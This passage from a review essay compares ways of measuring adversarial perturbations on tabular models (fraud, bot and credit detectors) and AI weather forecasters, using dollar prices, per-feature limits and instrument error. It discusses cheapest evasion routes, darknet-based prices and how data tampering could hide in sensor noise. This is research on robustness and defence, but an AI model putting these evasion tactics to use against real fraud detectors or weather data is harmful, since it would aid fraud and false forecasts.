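| 0.03 | 38.1 | 80.8 | 61.3 |
| 0.075 | 31.5 | 64.6 | 60.0 |

On Adult, a limit of 0.01 allows changes of less than one year of age, one hour of work or one level of education, so none of these features can change. Accuracy still fell by 20 points, and a limit 7.5 times as large lowered it by only about four more. Category switches, which are possible at any limit, probably caused most of the drop. The size of the limit had a much larger effect on the bank data.

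These accuracies cover only the altered records that satisfied the mined rules, so each row describes a different group of records. That may be why the network was more accurate on the bank data after the attack at 0.01 and before the solver step (90.3%) than with no attack. On Adult records that satisfied the rules before the solver step, Ben-Tov and colleagues' network was only about 2% accurate, while Yadav and colleagues report about 70% accuracy at nearly the same limit.

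One way to bring categories under a limit is to add them to the distance. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, do this in AURORA, a tool for testing models. It adds a scaled l2 distance for numbers to a count of changed one-hot columns, which is 2 for each switch. Attacks count for less once the total exceeds

2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the numerical ones. The first term alone lets an attack switch every category without a penalty. The second depends on where a feature's values lie instead of how much they vary. The median age in Adult is 37, which is 0.27 after range scaling. If the census had recorded year of birth, the median would be 0.73, so the threshold would be higher even though every change would have the same size.

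With CaFA's separate limits, there is no need to decide how much distance a category switch should count as. The disadvantage is that every switch counts the same, and so does every change to a number within the cap. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe their two measures as a stand-in for the attacker's effort, which other researchers measure in money.

### Why fewer changes broke fewer rules

Before the solver step, changing fewer features raised the share of altered phishing records that satisfied the rules from 19% to 50%, even though the attack did not yet have access to the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that fewer changes interfere less with the relationships between features.

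The original record normally satisfies the rules, and a rule can break only if at least one of its features changes. Suppose a rule links two of the ten phishing features, and an attack changes features at random. If the attack changes two features, there is a 62% chance that it changes neither of the rule's features. If it changes six, the chance is 13%. Across thousands of rules, changing fewer features therefore puts many fewer rules at risk of breaking.

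Smaller changes also make it easier to satisfy a rule that is an inequality. For example, the shares of empty links and external links can't add up to more than 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, raising each by 1/30 gives a total of about 0.87, which is still possible. Raising each by 0.2, the average largest change for MoEvA2, gives 1.2, which exceeds the limit.

But some rules require changing more features. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of total debt, which must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Changing only one of the three breaks the rule, however small the change, so a valid perturbation has to change at least two by amounts that keep the sum correct. An attack that minimises the number of changed features would need the rule as a constraint to find one.

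The benefit was also smaller on the other datasets. Cutting the number of changes raised the share of records that satisfied the rules from 10% to 16% on the bank data and from 17% to 21% on Adult. Once the solver had repaired the records, making fewer changes did not improve the success rate on any of the three datasets, and on the phishing data it lowered the rate from 67.0% to 58.5%. The remaining benefit was that the records differed from the originals in fewer places.

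### Eleven real phishing pages

A record that satisfies mined rules may still not correspond to any possible web page. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, all of which their network detected. They computed each page's features, ran the attacks, and checked by hand whether they could build a working page with the altered features. With the best versions of CaFA, they could do so for up to six of the 11.

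Tailoring the attack to tabular data helped considerably. Keeping values valid made some of the altered records realisable, and changing fewer features raised that number. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that limiting how far features changed reduced the work involved. However, they tested only 11 pages, so each accounts for about nine percentage points, which is too coarse to separate attacks with similar results.

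The mined rules did not improve on the version that only cut the number of changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the rules included obvious relationships, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but not subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. The solver's repaired records could therefore satisfy every mined rule and still be impossible.

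The form of the rules made the subtler relationships hard to find. To keep mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed each condition to compare a feature only with the same feature in another record. A rule can combine several such comparisons, but it can't add two shares and check that the total is at most 1.

The soundness test may also have been too easy. It broke known rules by replacing a feature's value with a random one, often far outside what the rule allows. CaFA changes ordered features by at most a thirtieth of their range, so its violations are likely to be smaller and harder to catch. A better test for this purpose would break each rule by an amount within the attack's budget.

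## Fraud and bot detection: measuring changes in money

An attacker who changes few features by small amounts probably saves effort, but neither limit in *CaFA* measures that effort. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso measure it in dollars. Their example is a fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. A fraudster can work out what it costs to switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, or to change the amount from $200 to $201, and that affects whether the attack is worth making. It's hard to say whether the first change is small, or whether anyone would notice the second.

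They also don't require the altered record to keep its true label. If a fraudster can afford a change and it gets past the detector, the change is a threat no matter how different the record looks.

### Early work on spam filters

The idea is older than research on adversarial images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer pays for each feature they change. The spammer alters an email only if the sum of these payments is less than the benefit of getting it through.

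A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a simpler cost:

c₁|δ₁| + c₂|δ₂| + … + cₙ|δₙ|

Here δ is the difference between the email the spammer sends and the one they would most like to send, and cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The price of removing the product's name is high because the email then generates fewer sales. They also showed that the cheapest way past a linear filter is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. This is the l1 result from the loan model, with prices in place of scales.

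### Why prices lead to an l1 norm

Kireev and colleagues likewise give each feature its own cost and add the costs up. If every feature is a number with a fixed price per unit, the same for increases and decreases, the total is Lowd and Meek's formula, a weighted l1 norm. The weights rescale each feature so that one unit is the change a dollar buys. Prices also favor p = 1 because the total cost of several changes is the sum of their separate costs. Two purchases of $30 cost $60, but their l2 size is about $42 and their l∞ size is $30.

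Suppose a linear bot detector flags an account that scores 3 points too high. The operator can make three kinds of change, with made-up effects and prices:

| Change | Price | Points removed | Points per dollar | Cost of removing 3 points this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a like | $0.025 | 0.001 | 0.04 | $75 |
| Buy a reply | $2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | $30 |
| Delete a tweet | $0.50 in lost advertising | 0.01 | 0.02 | $150 |

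If we measure each change in dollars and look for the smallest attack under each norm, we get three different shopping lists:

| Norm | Likes | Replies | Deleted tweets | Size under the norm | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | $0 | $30 | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| l2 | $10 | $25 | $5 | $27.39 | $40 |
| l∞ | $18.75 | $18.75 | $18.75 | $18.75 | $56.25 |

Only the l1 size equals the amount the attacker pays. The l∞ attack has the smallest size of the three but costs almost twice as much as buying 15 replies.

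Prices can also differ by direction. Deleting a tweet costs this operator $0.50, but posting a convincing new one might cost $2. Kireev and colleagues allow for this with separate prices for raising and lowering a value. The result is no longer a norm, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same size, but it is nearly as easy to use. The attack applies the price that matches the sign of each change, then treats the total as a weighted l1 norm.

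Fixed prices call for a weighted l0 count instead of l1. If a forger charges the same for a payslip whatever salary it shows, the attacker's cost depends only on whether income changes. The same applies to categorical features such as the type of payment card, where the price of switching to a new type replaces the fixed distance between one-hot vectors.

Adding up prices can also overstate the cost when one purchase changes several features. Someone who buys an old account, for example, gets its age, tweets and followers for a single payment. Kireev and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing features that don't depend on one another.

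### Subtracting the cost from the gain

A fixed budget treats every successful attack as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues instead define the attacker's utility as

gain − cost

and assume the attacker goes ahead only if this is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, the condition becomes cost ≤ gain − τ, so each record has its own budget. Dalvi and colleagues had the same rule for when to attack, but in their model every spam email that got through was worth the same amount.

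In the bot example, the cheapest attack costs $30. With τ at zero, an operator would pay that for an account that earns $50 but not for one that earns $25. A defender who assumed a fixed budget of $40 would protect the $25 account unnecessarily and ignore a $100 attack on an account that earns $1,000.

The gain can also account for the risk of getting caught. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 would reduce the gain by $100. This measures an examiner's attention in dollars, like everything else, which the importance weights for credit applications don't do.

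### Where the prices came from

The experiments used three datasets. TwitterBot describes about 3,400 accounts run by people or bots, IEEECIS has about 600,000 card transactions, and HomeCredit is the set of loan requests that Mathov and colleagues also attacked. These are the main prices:

| Dataset | Change | Price | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | One more like or retweet per tweet | $0.025 | Number of followers |
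| | One more tweet or reply | $2 | |
| IEEECIS | Device type | $0.10 | Transaction amount |
| | Email domain | $0.20 | |
| | Type of payment card | $20 | |
| HomeCredit | Day or hour of the application | $0.10 | Size of the loan |
| | Each extra dollar of income | $1 | |
| | Phone number | $10 | |
| | Car ownership or occupation | $100 | |
| | Education or family status | $1,000 | |
| | One step up in an outside credit score | $10,000 | |

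The card, phone and Twitter prices are estimates based on darknet markets. Kireev and colleagues chose most of the other prices for illustration.

The credit-score price shows how to handle a cost that isn't proportional to the change. In credit piggybacking, someone with a good rating shares their credit for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal moves the buyer halfway to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. The cost of moving from x to x′ is therefore

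$10,000 × |log₂(1 − x) − log₂(1 − x′)|

If we replace the score x with log₂(1 − x), each unit of change again costs a fixed amount, so the cost can be included in a weighted l1 norm.

Some of the prices are doubtful even as illustrations. An applicant who lies about income doesn't pay a dollar for each dollar claimed. The Twitter prices apply to averages, but if $0.025 buys a single like, raising the average by one on an account with 1,000 tweets takes 1,000 likes and costs $25. Subtracting a cost in dollars from a gain in followers also mixes units again, and makes sense only if a follower is worth $1.

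### Attacks on a dollar budget

The attack is a greedy search. Starting from the original record, it tries every single-feature change, picks the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats until the model gives the wrong answer or the budget runs out. The table shows the attack's percentage success rates, averaged over logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

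| Attacker's limit | IEEECIS | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for IEEECIS, $1,000 for TwitterBot | 45.3 | 80.2 |
| $30 for IEEECIS, $10,000 for TwitterBot | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| Cost no higher than the gain | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| No limit | 68.2 | 87.0 |

The gain matters most on TwitterBot. An operator with $10,000 could disguise 85% of the accounts, but only about 22% would be worth disguising if each follower is worth a dollar. On IEEECIS, the break-even limit gives almost the same result as the $30 budget.

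The 68.2% figure for IEEECIS looks wrong. The three changes cost $20.30 together, so an attacker with $30 can make all of them and shouldn't do worse than one with no limit. When Kireev and colleagues kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one, the two rates were equal, at about 56%. The 68.2% may be an error or cover a different set of models.

The greedy search usually finds an attack at or near the minimum cost. On IEEECIS, its attacks on TabNet cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three models, the median ratio was 1 and the average was 1.80, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. At these prices, a ratio that high can happen only when the attack includes a $20 card although a new device or email address would have been enough. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of projected gradient descent adapted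 to the same prices.

Attacks on TabNet earned an average of $125 per successful transaction. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the attacker gains the whole loan and most of the changes cost very little by comparison.

### Training against a budget

Before training a defence, Kireev and colleagues checked how accurate the models would be without the features an attacker can pay to change. Such a model is immune to every attack in these experiments, so a defended model is useful only if it is more accurate than this one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

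| Dataset | All features | Purchasable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 77.5 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
| IEEECIS | 75.5 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
| HomeCredit | 68.0 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

On TwitterBot, removing them lowers performance by only 0.2 points, so there was no reason to train a defence. Anyone planning to estimate prices could sensibly run the same check first.

For the other two datasets, they used adversarial training with a cost budget instead of the usual lp budget. On IEEECIS, TabNet's accuracy fell from 77% with no defence to 73%, 72%, 69% and 66% with budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. Against the models trained this way, the attacker made a substantial profit only by spending more than the budget assumed in training. But they concluded that at $30 it would be better to remove the features.

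The first three budgets allow the same purchases, a new device and a new email domain, which together cost $0.30. The extra accuracy lost between $1 and $10 must therefore come from perturbations that no attacker could buy. To make training fast, the method lets categories change by fractions, so $10 pays for half of a $20 card. The published procedure also doesn't keep one-hot columns between 0 and 1. With $1 to spend on a $0.10 device change, it could turn (1, 0) into (−9, 10). Limiting the columns to that range would fix this second problem.

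### When a fixed budget protects the wrong loans

Training against a fixed budget worked poorly on HomeCredit when the attacker cared about profit. Most of the models trained this way were little better than one with no defence, and training with a budget of $4,000 increased the attacker's average profit in some tests. An attacker could justify spending far more than $4,000 to get a $500,000 loan.

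Kireev and colleagues average the profit over successful attacks only. Suppose attacks on a $200,000 loan and an $800,000 loan both succeed at almost no cost. The average profit is $500,000. If a defence stops the attack on the smaller loan, the average rises to $800,000, although the total falls from $1 million to $800,000. So a higher average doesn't show that the lender lost more money. Total profit across all the applications would be a better measure.

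Their alternative gives each record a training budget equal to its gain minus τ, or zero if that is negative. With τ at $500,000, a $600,000 loan gets a budget of $100,000 and a $450,000 loan gets none. A lower τ gives larger budgets and therefore stronger protection. On HomeCredit, setting τ to $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% and left accuracy at 68%. With τ at $300,000, accuracy fell to 57%, barely above that of the model with the purchasable features removed.

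At the same accuracy, training against profit-seeking attackers consistently left them with less profit than fixed-budget training did. Neither method was clearly better against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit-seeking attackers when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim.

The recommendation is weaker if the attacker can change the gain. In another IEEECIS test, the attacker could raise the transaction amount at a cost of $1 per dollar. Each extra dollar raised the gain and the cost equally, so the attacker could try higher amounts without losing profit. Defended models still did better than undefended ones, but a lower τ no longer reliably gave more protection.

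### Separate limits for each feature in decision trees

Fraud and spam detectors often use decision trees, which classify a record through a series of tests, such as whether an account has more than 200 likes. Most methods for making trees robust limit the change to each feature separately. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) rate the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. These ratings determine how far the feature can fall (l) and rise (h), so a feature with value x can move anywhere from x − l to x + h. The intervals form a box around the record, like an l∞ ball except that its width can differ between features and the record may be off-center.

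Boxes suit decision trees because a box limits each feature separately and each split tests only one feature. To evaluate a threshold, the training method finds the records that an attacker could move across it and assumes they end up on whichever side makes the split worse. With a shared budget, whether a record can cross one threshold depends on how much of the budget the attacker has already used to cross others.

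The disadvantage is that costs aren't added together across features. If the operator in the bot example can spend up to $20 on each of the three features, the box includes an attack that costs $60 but excludes the cheapest successful attack, 15 replies for $30. Kireev and colleagues make the same general objection, that separate limits can't capture the total cost of an attack.

Chen and colleagues train their trees on boxes but test them with a weighted l1 cost, which multiplies each change by a weight for its rating and direction and adds up the results. Their data has 25 features of links posted on Twitter, such as the number of servers a link passes through. For the costs below, one unit of change counts as 1, 2 or 4 if it is rated negligible, low or medium in cost, and changes rated high are impossible.

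| Training limits, as a share of each feature's maximum | Accuracy (%) | Legitimate links flagged (%) | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 0.03 for every feature | 96.6 | 5.5 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 for every feature | 91.9 | 12.0 | 0.156 |
| 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 by rating | 96.5 | 4.1 | 0.106 |
| 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 by rating | 97.8 | 2.7 | 0.104 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the model in the fourth row makes evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training does. The model with equal limits of 0.10 makes it 15.6 times as expensive, but flags 12% of legitimate links. The strongest evidence for limits based on cost is in the last row, where the model beats the one with equal limits of 0.03 on all three measures. Part of that lead may come from the training algorithm, since the models with equal limits were trained with an older one.

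The test also shows that at least some attacks on the fourth model succeeded within the limits used to train its trees. At these weights, moving any one feature to its limit gives a weighted distance of 0.12, so any attack with a smaller distance keeps all features within their limits. The average successful attack had a distance of 0.106.

Tree methods can add up costs, though. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by a list of rules, each with a price, and a total budget. A rule might let the operator add up to 400 likes for $10, so 401 likes would cost $20 because the operator has to use the rule twice. Kireev and colleagues list *TREANT* among the methods with separate limits, but its definition of an attack requires the total price of the rules used to fit within the budget. Chen and colleagues object that working through the combinations of rules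 makes training slow.

### Who sets the prices

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to set a price by hand for every feature and repeat the work for each new domain. Their own range-scaled limits come automatically from the data. The HomeCredit prices support the objection, since setting them required a theory of credit piggybacking and a guess at the cost of a fake diploma.

Kireev and colleagues reply that an lp budget needs domain knowledge too, because someone has to decide how large a perturbation is acceptable. That seems right, since a thirtieth of the range is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether an attacker could afford the change. They add that a defender needs only a lower bound on the prices, because a system that withstands attackers at the assumed prices will also withstand attackers who have to pay more.

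The reasoning in this reply is sound for a fixed budget. If every real price is at least as high as the assumed one, any change the attacker can afford is in the set that the model withstands. But the reply assumes that the model withstands the whole set, which adversarial training doesn't prove.

A low bound can also reduce accuracy. Zero is always a safe lower bound, but it assumes the attacker can change the feature for free, so the model might as well ignore that feature. On HomeCredit, that would reduce accuracy to 55.6%.

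A defender facing an attacker who seeks profit also needs an upper bound on the attacker's gain. If the defender assumes a follower is worth $1 to a bot operator but it is worth $3, the operator's real budget is larger than the assumed one, even when all the prices are correct.

### When the bound is wrong

Overestimating a single price can break the guarantee. In the bot example, the operator can remove at most 2 points with $20, so the detector withstands a $20 budget. But if a reply really costs $1, not $2, the operator can remove all 3 points for $15.

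This could easily happen with prices from darknet markets, which are estimates of what a typical buyer pays. A fraudster who already has several stolen cards pays nothing extra to switch card types. Someone who buys software to disguise a device can use it for thousands of transactions, so the cost per transaction may be far below $0.10.

Kireev and colleagues report that an attacker with $1,000 makes a high profit against a model trained for a budget of $10. Dividing every price by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the budget by 100, so the same would happen if the attacker had $10 and the defender had overestimated every price a hundredfold. The researchers didn't test errors in the price of one feature relative to another, and they describe wrong assumptions about the attacker as the main limitation of their work.

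A valid lower bound on prices can also cause harm when honest people respond to the model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies systems in which everyone wants approval and will pay for it, whether or not they deserve it. Suppose creditworthy applicants score 10, the others score 6, and the bank believes that each can afford to add 5 points. To keep the others out, the bank has to set the pass mark above 11. If prices are so high that people can add only half a point, the creditworthy applicants reach 10.5 and the bank rejects everyone. The bank's assumed price was a correct lower bound, but a pass mark of 8 would have classified everyone correctly.

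Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general version of this for linear models. For any two different cost functions of the kind they study, however close, they can construct data on which each has a perfect classifier, but using the classifier for the wrong cost function can give an error rate of 50% or more. They chose the data to make the mistake as harmful as possible, so a small pricing error may usually do less damage, but no guarantee of this can hold for all data.

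Their remedy is to choose a set of plausible costs and train the model to have the lowest possible error under the worst of them. For example, a reply might cost anywhere from $1 to $3. If only attackers change their records, the worst case is the lowest price for every feature, so only the lower end of each range matters. If honest applicants respond too, the upper end also matters, because a high price may stop them from reaching the pass mark. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set broad enough to include the true cost but no larger than necessary.

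## Weather forecasting: scaling changes by measurement error

Changes to the atmosphere have no listed price, but changes to weather data can be scaled by measurement error instead. The data comes from instruments such as barometers and satellites, and meteorologists estimate the size of each instrument's error. A change smaller than the usual error may be mistaken for noise.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) used a scale of this kind to attack GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. In their experiments, each snapshot has roughly 80 numbers for each of 65,160 grid points, more than five million in total. These include temperatures, wind speeds and pressures, many of them at several heights.

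Forecasters produce the numbers by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast based on earlier ones. Meteorologists call the gap between that short forecast and the final value the background error.

### A separate limit for each variable

Let bᵥ be the typical background error of variable v. Imgrund and colleagues estimated it by running GenCast one step ahead from past weather data and averaging the squared errors over all grid points. In their attack, the changes to each variable must average zero over the globe and satisfy

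√((δ₁ᵥ² + δ₂ᵥ² + … + δₙᵥ²) / n) ≤ ε · bᵥ

where n is the number of grid points. Within one variable, this is an l2 norm divided by √n. Across variables it works like l∞, because changing the temperature uses up none of the allowance for wind. Dividing by bᵥ removes the units.

They set ε at 0.25%. About 100 satellites feed the European forecasting centre's system, so they estimated that an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error, and chose a lower figure to be cautious. The scale depends on the forecasting model as well as the instruments. A more accurate model has smaller background errors, so it would give the attacker a smaller budget.

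For 100 large population centres, the attack altered the data two days before a target date to create a false forecast of extreme weather. On average, a noise level of about 0.08% was enough for temperature and wind, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At 0.25%, the attack raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C, the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. At the same noise level, it also hid real events, moving Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

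The formula counts every grid point equally, but the points are closer together near the poles. The regions beyond 60° north and south contain about a third of the points but only 13% of the Earth's surface, so changing a given area there uses more of the budget. Imgrund and colleagues found that places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, and suspect the grid is the reason.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, avoid this problem by weighting squared, standardised changes by the cosine of the latitude. They search for changes to the starting data, as an adversarial attack does, but their aim is to make forecasts more accurate.

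### What the percentages refer to

The formula in the GenCast study limits the size of the changes, not their number, although the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which sounds like an l0 count. The method holds no value fixed, so the attack can slightly alter nearly all of the five million numbers. Imgrund and colleagues justify changes across the whole globe by noting that a polar-orbiting satellite scans the entire Earth about every 12 hours.

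The meaning of the 0.25% is also unclear, because the study defines it as the attacker's noise divided by the background error but labels it in its graphs as an increase in noise. The two differ because independent errors add as squares. If the background error is 1 and the attacker's noise is 0.0025, the total is √(1 + 0.0025²), an increase of only 0.0003%.

| Meaning of 0.25% | Attacker's noise / background error | Increase in total noise | Largest possible change to one value |
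|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the attacker's noise | 0.25% | 0.0003% | 0.64 background errors |
| Increase in total noise | 7.1% | 0.25% | 18 background errors |

The last column assumes that the attacker uses almost the whole budget for a variable at one grid point. A change of 18 background errors should fail a routine comparison with nearby points, so under that assumption the formula would also need a cap on each value, like the one Shirian and colleagues added to l1 attacks on images.

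The study's detection results fit the larger noise better. The test checks whether the total variance is higher than expected, assuming that the defender knows the normal variance exactly. With five million values, chance alone shifts the measured variance by about 0.06%. If the attacker's noise were only 0.25% of the background error, it would add 0.0006% to the variance, and the test would flag attacks about as often as clean data. But the average detection rate was 3.1% for wind, 0.2% for rain, and 46% for a rival method's temperature attacks, even though that method reached the extreme-weather threshold within the 0.25% budget on average. A minority of attacks that needed far more noise could also explain these differences, so the results are inconclusive.

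### One pressure change on two scales

We can compare the natural variation in sea-level pressure with the error of the instrument. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 913 to 1,068 hectopascals (hPa), a range of about 155 hPa, in global data from the periods of 285 tropical cyclones. *Atmospheric Pressure*, part of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, sets a target uncertainty of 0.1 hPa for barometers.

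| Change in pressure | Share of the natural range | Multiple of the barometer's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 hPa | 0.03% | 0.5 |
| 2 hPa | 1.3% | 20 |
| 5.2 hPa (the 1/30 limit from *CaFA*) | 3.3% | 52 |

Suppose an attacker adds 2 hPa to one station's pressure readings. This change is small compared with natural variation. Even if pressure in that city varies by only 50 hPa over a year, the change is 4% of the range, and 1,015 hPa is as ordinary a reading as 1,013 hPa. But it is 20 times the barometer's uncertainty of 0.1 hPa, so a second barometer next to the first would reveal it. The WMO target applies to new barometers in a laboratory, and those in the field may be less accurate. Even with an uncertainty of 0.5 hPa, the change would be four times the uncertainty, which is too large to look like normal error.

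An attacker whose changes must stay hidden in sensor noise should therefore use the instrument's error as the scale. Natural variation is the better scale for checking whether a value could occur. A reading can pass that check and still attract attention. Deng and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

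A change smaller than the measurement error can still be detectable if it is the same in every reading. Suppose the attacker adds 0.05 hPa to every reading from a barometer whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 hPa. The shift can't be detected from one reading, but the average of 100 readings has a random error of 0.01 hPa, and the shift is five times as large. The rule that changes must average zero over the globe doesn't prevent such constant shifts, because the attacker can permanently raise one station's readings and lower another's.

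The correlation between errors at different heights also matters. *Diagnostics of radiosonde uncertainties*, from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, estimates this correlation for balloon-borne instruments. For instruments made by Vaisala, errors at different standard heights are almost unrelated. If an attacker warmed a whole Vaisala profile by the same small amount, the change would have a pattern that random errors rarely produce.

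### Attacks scaled by natural variation

Deng and colleagues attacked GraphCast, an earlier Google model, by letting each standardised input change by up to three standard deviations. If sea-level pressure has a standard deviation of 10 hPa, that is 30 hPa, or 300 times the WMO target. They tried to redirect the predicted paths of tropical cyclones and succeeded for about 65% of their target paths. To judge realism, they checked whether the altered values stayed within the natural range. The pressures did, but they could still have changed by more than a barometer's error would hide.

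In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their attacks on FourCastNet, another AI weather model, with random noise of size 0.3 in all 20 of its variables. They conclude that the attacks are smaller than the noise. In l2 norm, the attack that altered surface temperature everywhere was 0.565 times the size of the noise, and the one that altered temperature only over part of South America was 0.105 times its size.

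But the noise covers 20 variables and the attack only one. Within surface temperature, the ratio is 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5. The South American patch has 60,000 of the model's 20.8 million input values, and the ratio within it is about 2.0. Both attacks are therefore larger than the noise on the values they change. If the noise is measured in standard deviations and one standard deviation of surface temperature is 20 °C, the worldwide attack typically changes the temperature by about 15 °C.

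Large changes make sense in a test of stability, because they don't have to go unnoticed. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) adds noise of one standard deviation to each variable, and ten standard deviations in a further test, to see whether long forecasts break down.

### Variables linked by physical laws

Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the temperature of a layer of air determines its thickness. Between the heights where pressure is 1,000 and 500 hPa, the formula is

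thickness in metres = 29.3 × average temperature in kelvins × ln(1,000 / 500)

Warming the layer between the 1,000 hPa and 500 hPa levels by 1 °C makes it about 20 metres thicker, which raises the 500 hPa level by the same amount if the 1,000 hPa level stays at the same height. Suppose the typical error is 1 °C for temperature and 20 metres for the height of the 500 hPa level. Suppose also that the two normally agree with the formula to within 4 metres, because data assimilation adjusts them together.

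| Change in temperature | Change in height | Largest change, in units of its own error | Mismatch | Mismatch / normal mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 °C | +20 m | 1 | 0 m | 0 |
| +1 °C | none | 1 | 20 m | 5 |
| +1 °C | −20 m | 1 | 40 m | 10 |

None of the three perturbations changes any variable by more than a typical error. Taken together, the changes in the top row describe slightly warmer air, but those in the bottom row describe air that can't exist. Leaving the height unchanged also gives air that can't exist, just as changing one part of a debt without changing the total makes the sum wrong. Arif and colleagues consider it an advantage that their attack changes temperature without changing related variables such as wind and surface pressure.

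The cyclone attack shows the problem in real data. It raises the 500 hPa level to a maximum height about 430 metres above the natural maximum, which Deng and colleagues call a slight excess. With the same pressure at sea level, the air below would have to be about 21 °C warmer than it was under the natural maximum. But they list only the temperatures at the 300 and 500 hPa levels as attacked, so most of the air below keeps its original temperature. Their anomaly detector checks each variable separately, so it can't detect the contradiction. It flagged 30% of the attacks at a threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed.

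Forecasters already use some joint checks. The manual for COSMO, a regional weather model, lists a hydrostatic thickness check based on this relationship. A Mahalanobis distance could in principle cover all these relationships at once, but a covariance matrix for five million values has 25 trillion entries, so separate checks for known laws are more practical.

Imgrund and colleagues didn't make their attack obey physical laws. They accept that inconsistencies might reveal it, but point out that real observations also break the laws slightly because of measurement errors. How much a joint check would help depends on what their 0.25% means. If the attacker changes only temperature, with noise that is 7.1% of its error, the variance of temperature rises by 0.5%, about what chance produces across 65,160 points. In the example above, the variance of the mismatch rises by 12.5%, which would be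 easy to detect. If the noise is instead 0.25% of the error, the mismatch's variance rises by only 0.016%, and the joint check would miss it too.

A forecast can look wrong even when its inputs pass as normal. Froelich and Engelke (2026) found in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* that standard attacks on GraphCast can control a cyclone's path, but the resulting forecasts lack realistic temperature and wind gradients.

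*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) therefore uses GenCast itself to generate changes that resemble natural variations of the atmosphere. This keeps related variables consistent with each other without a list of physical laws, but which changes count as plausible then depends on a learned model, as with the autoencoder's latent distance.
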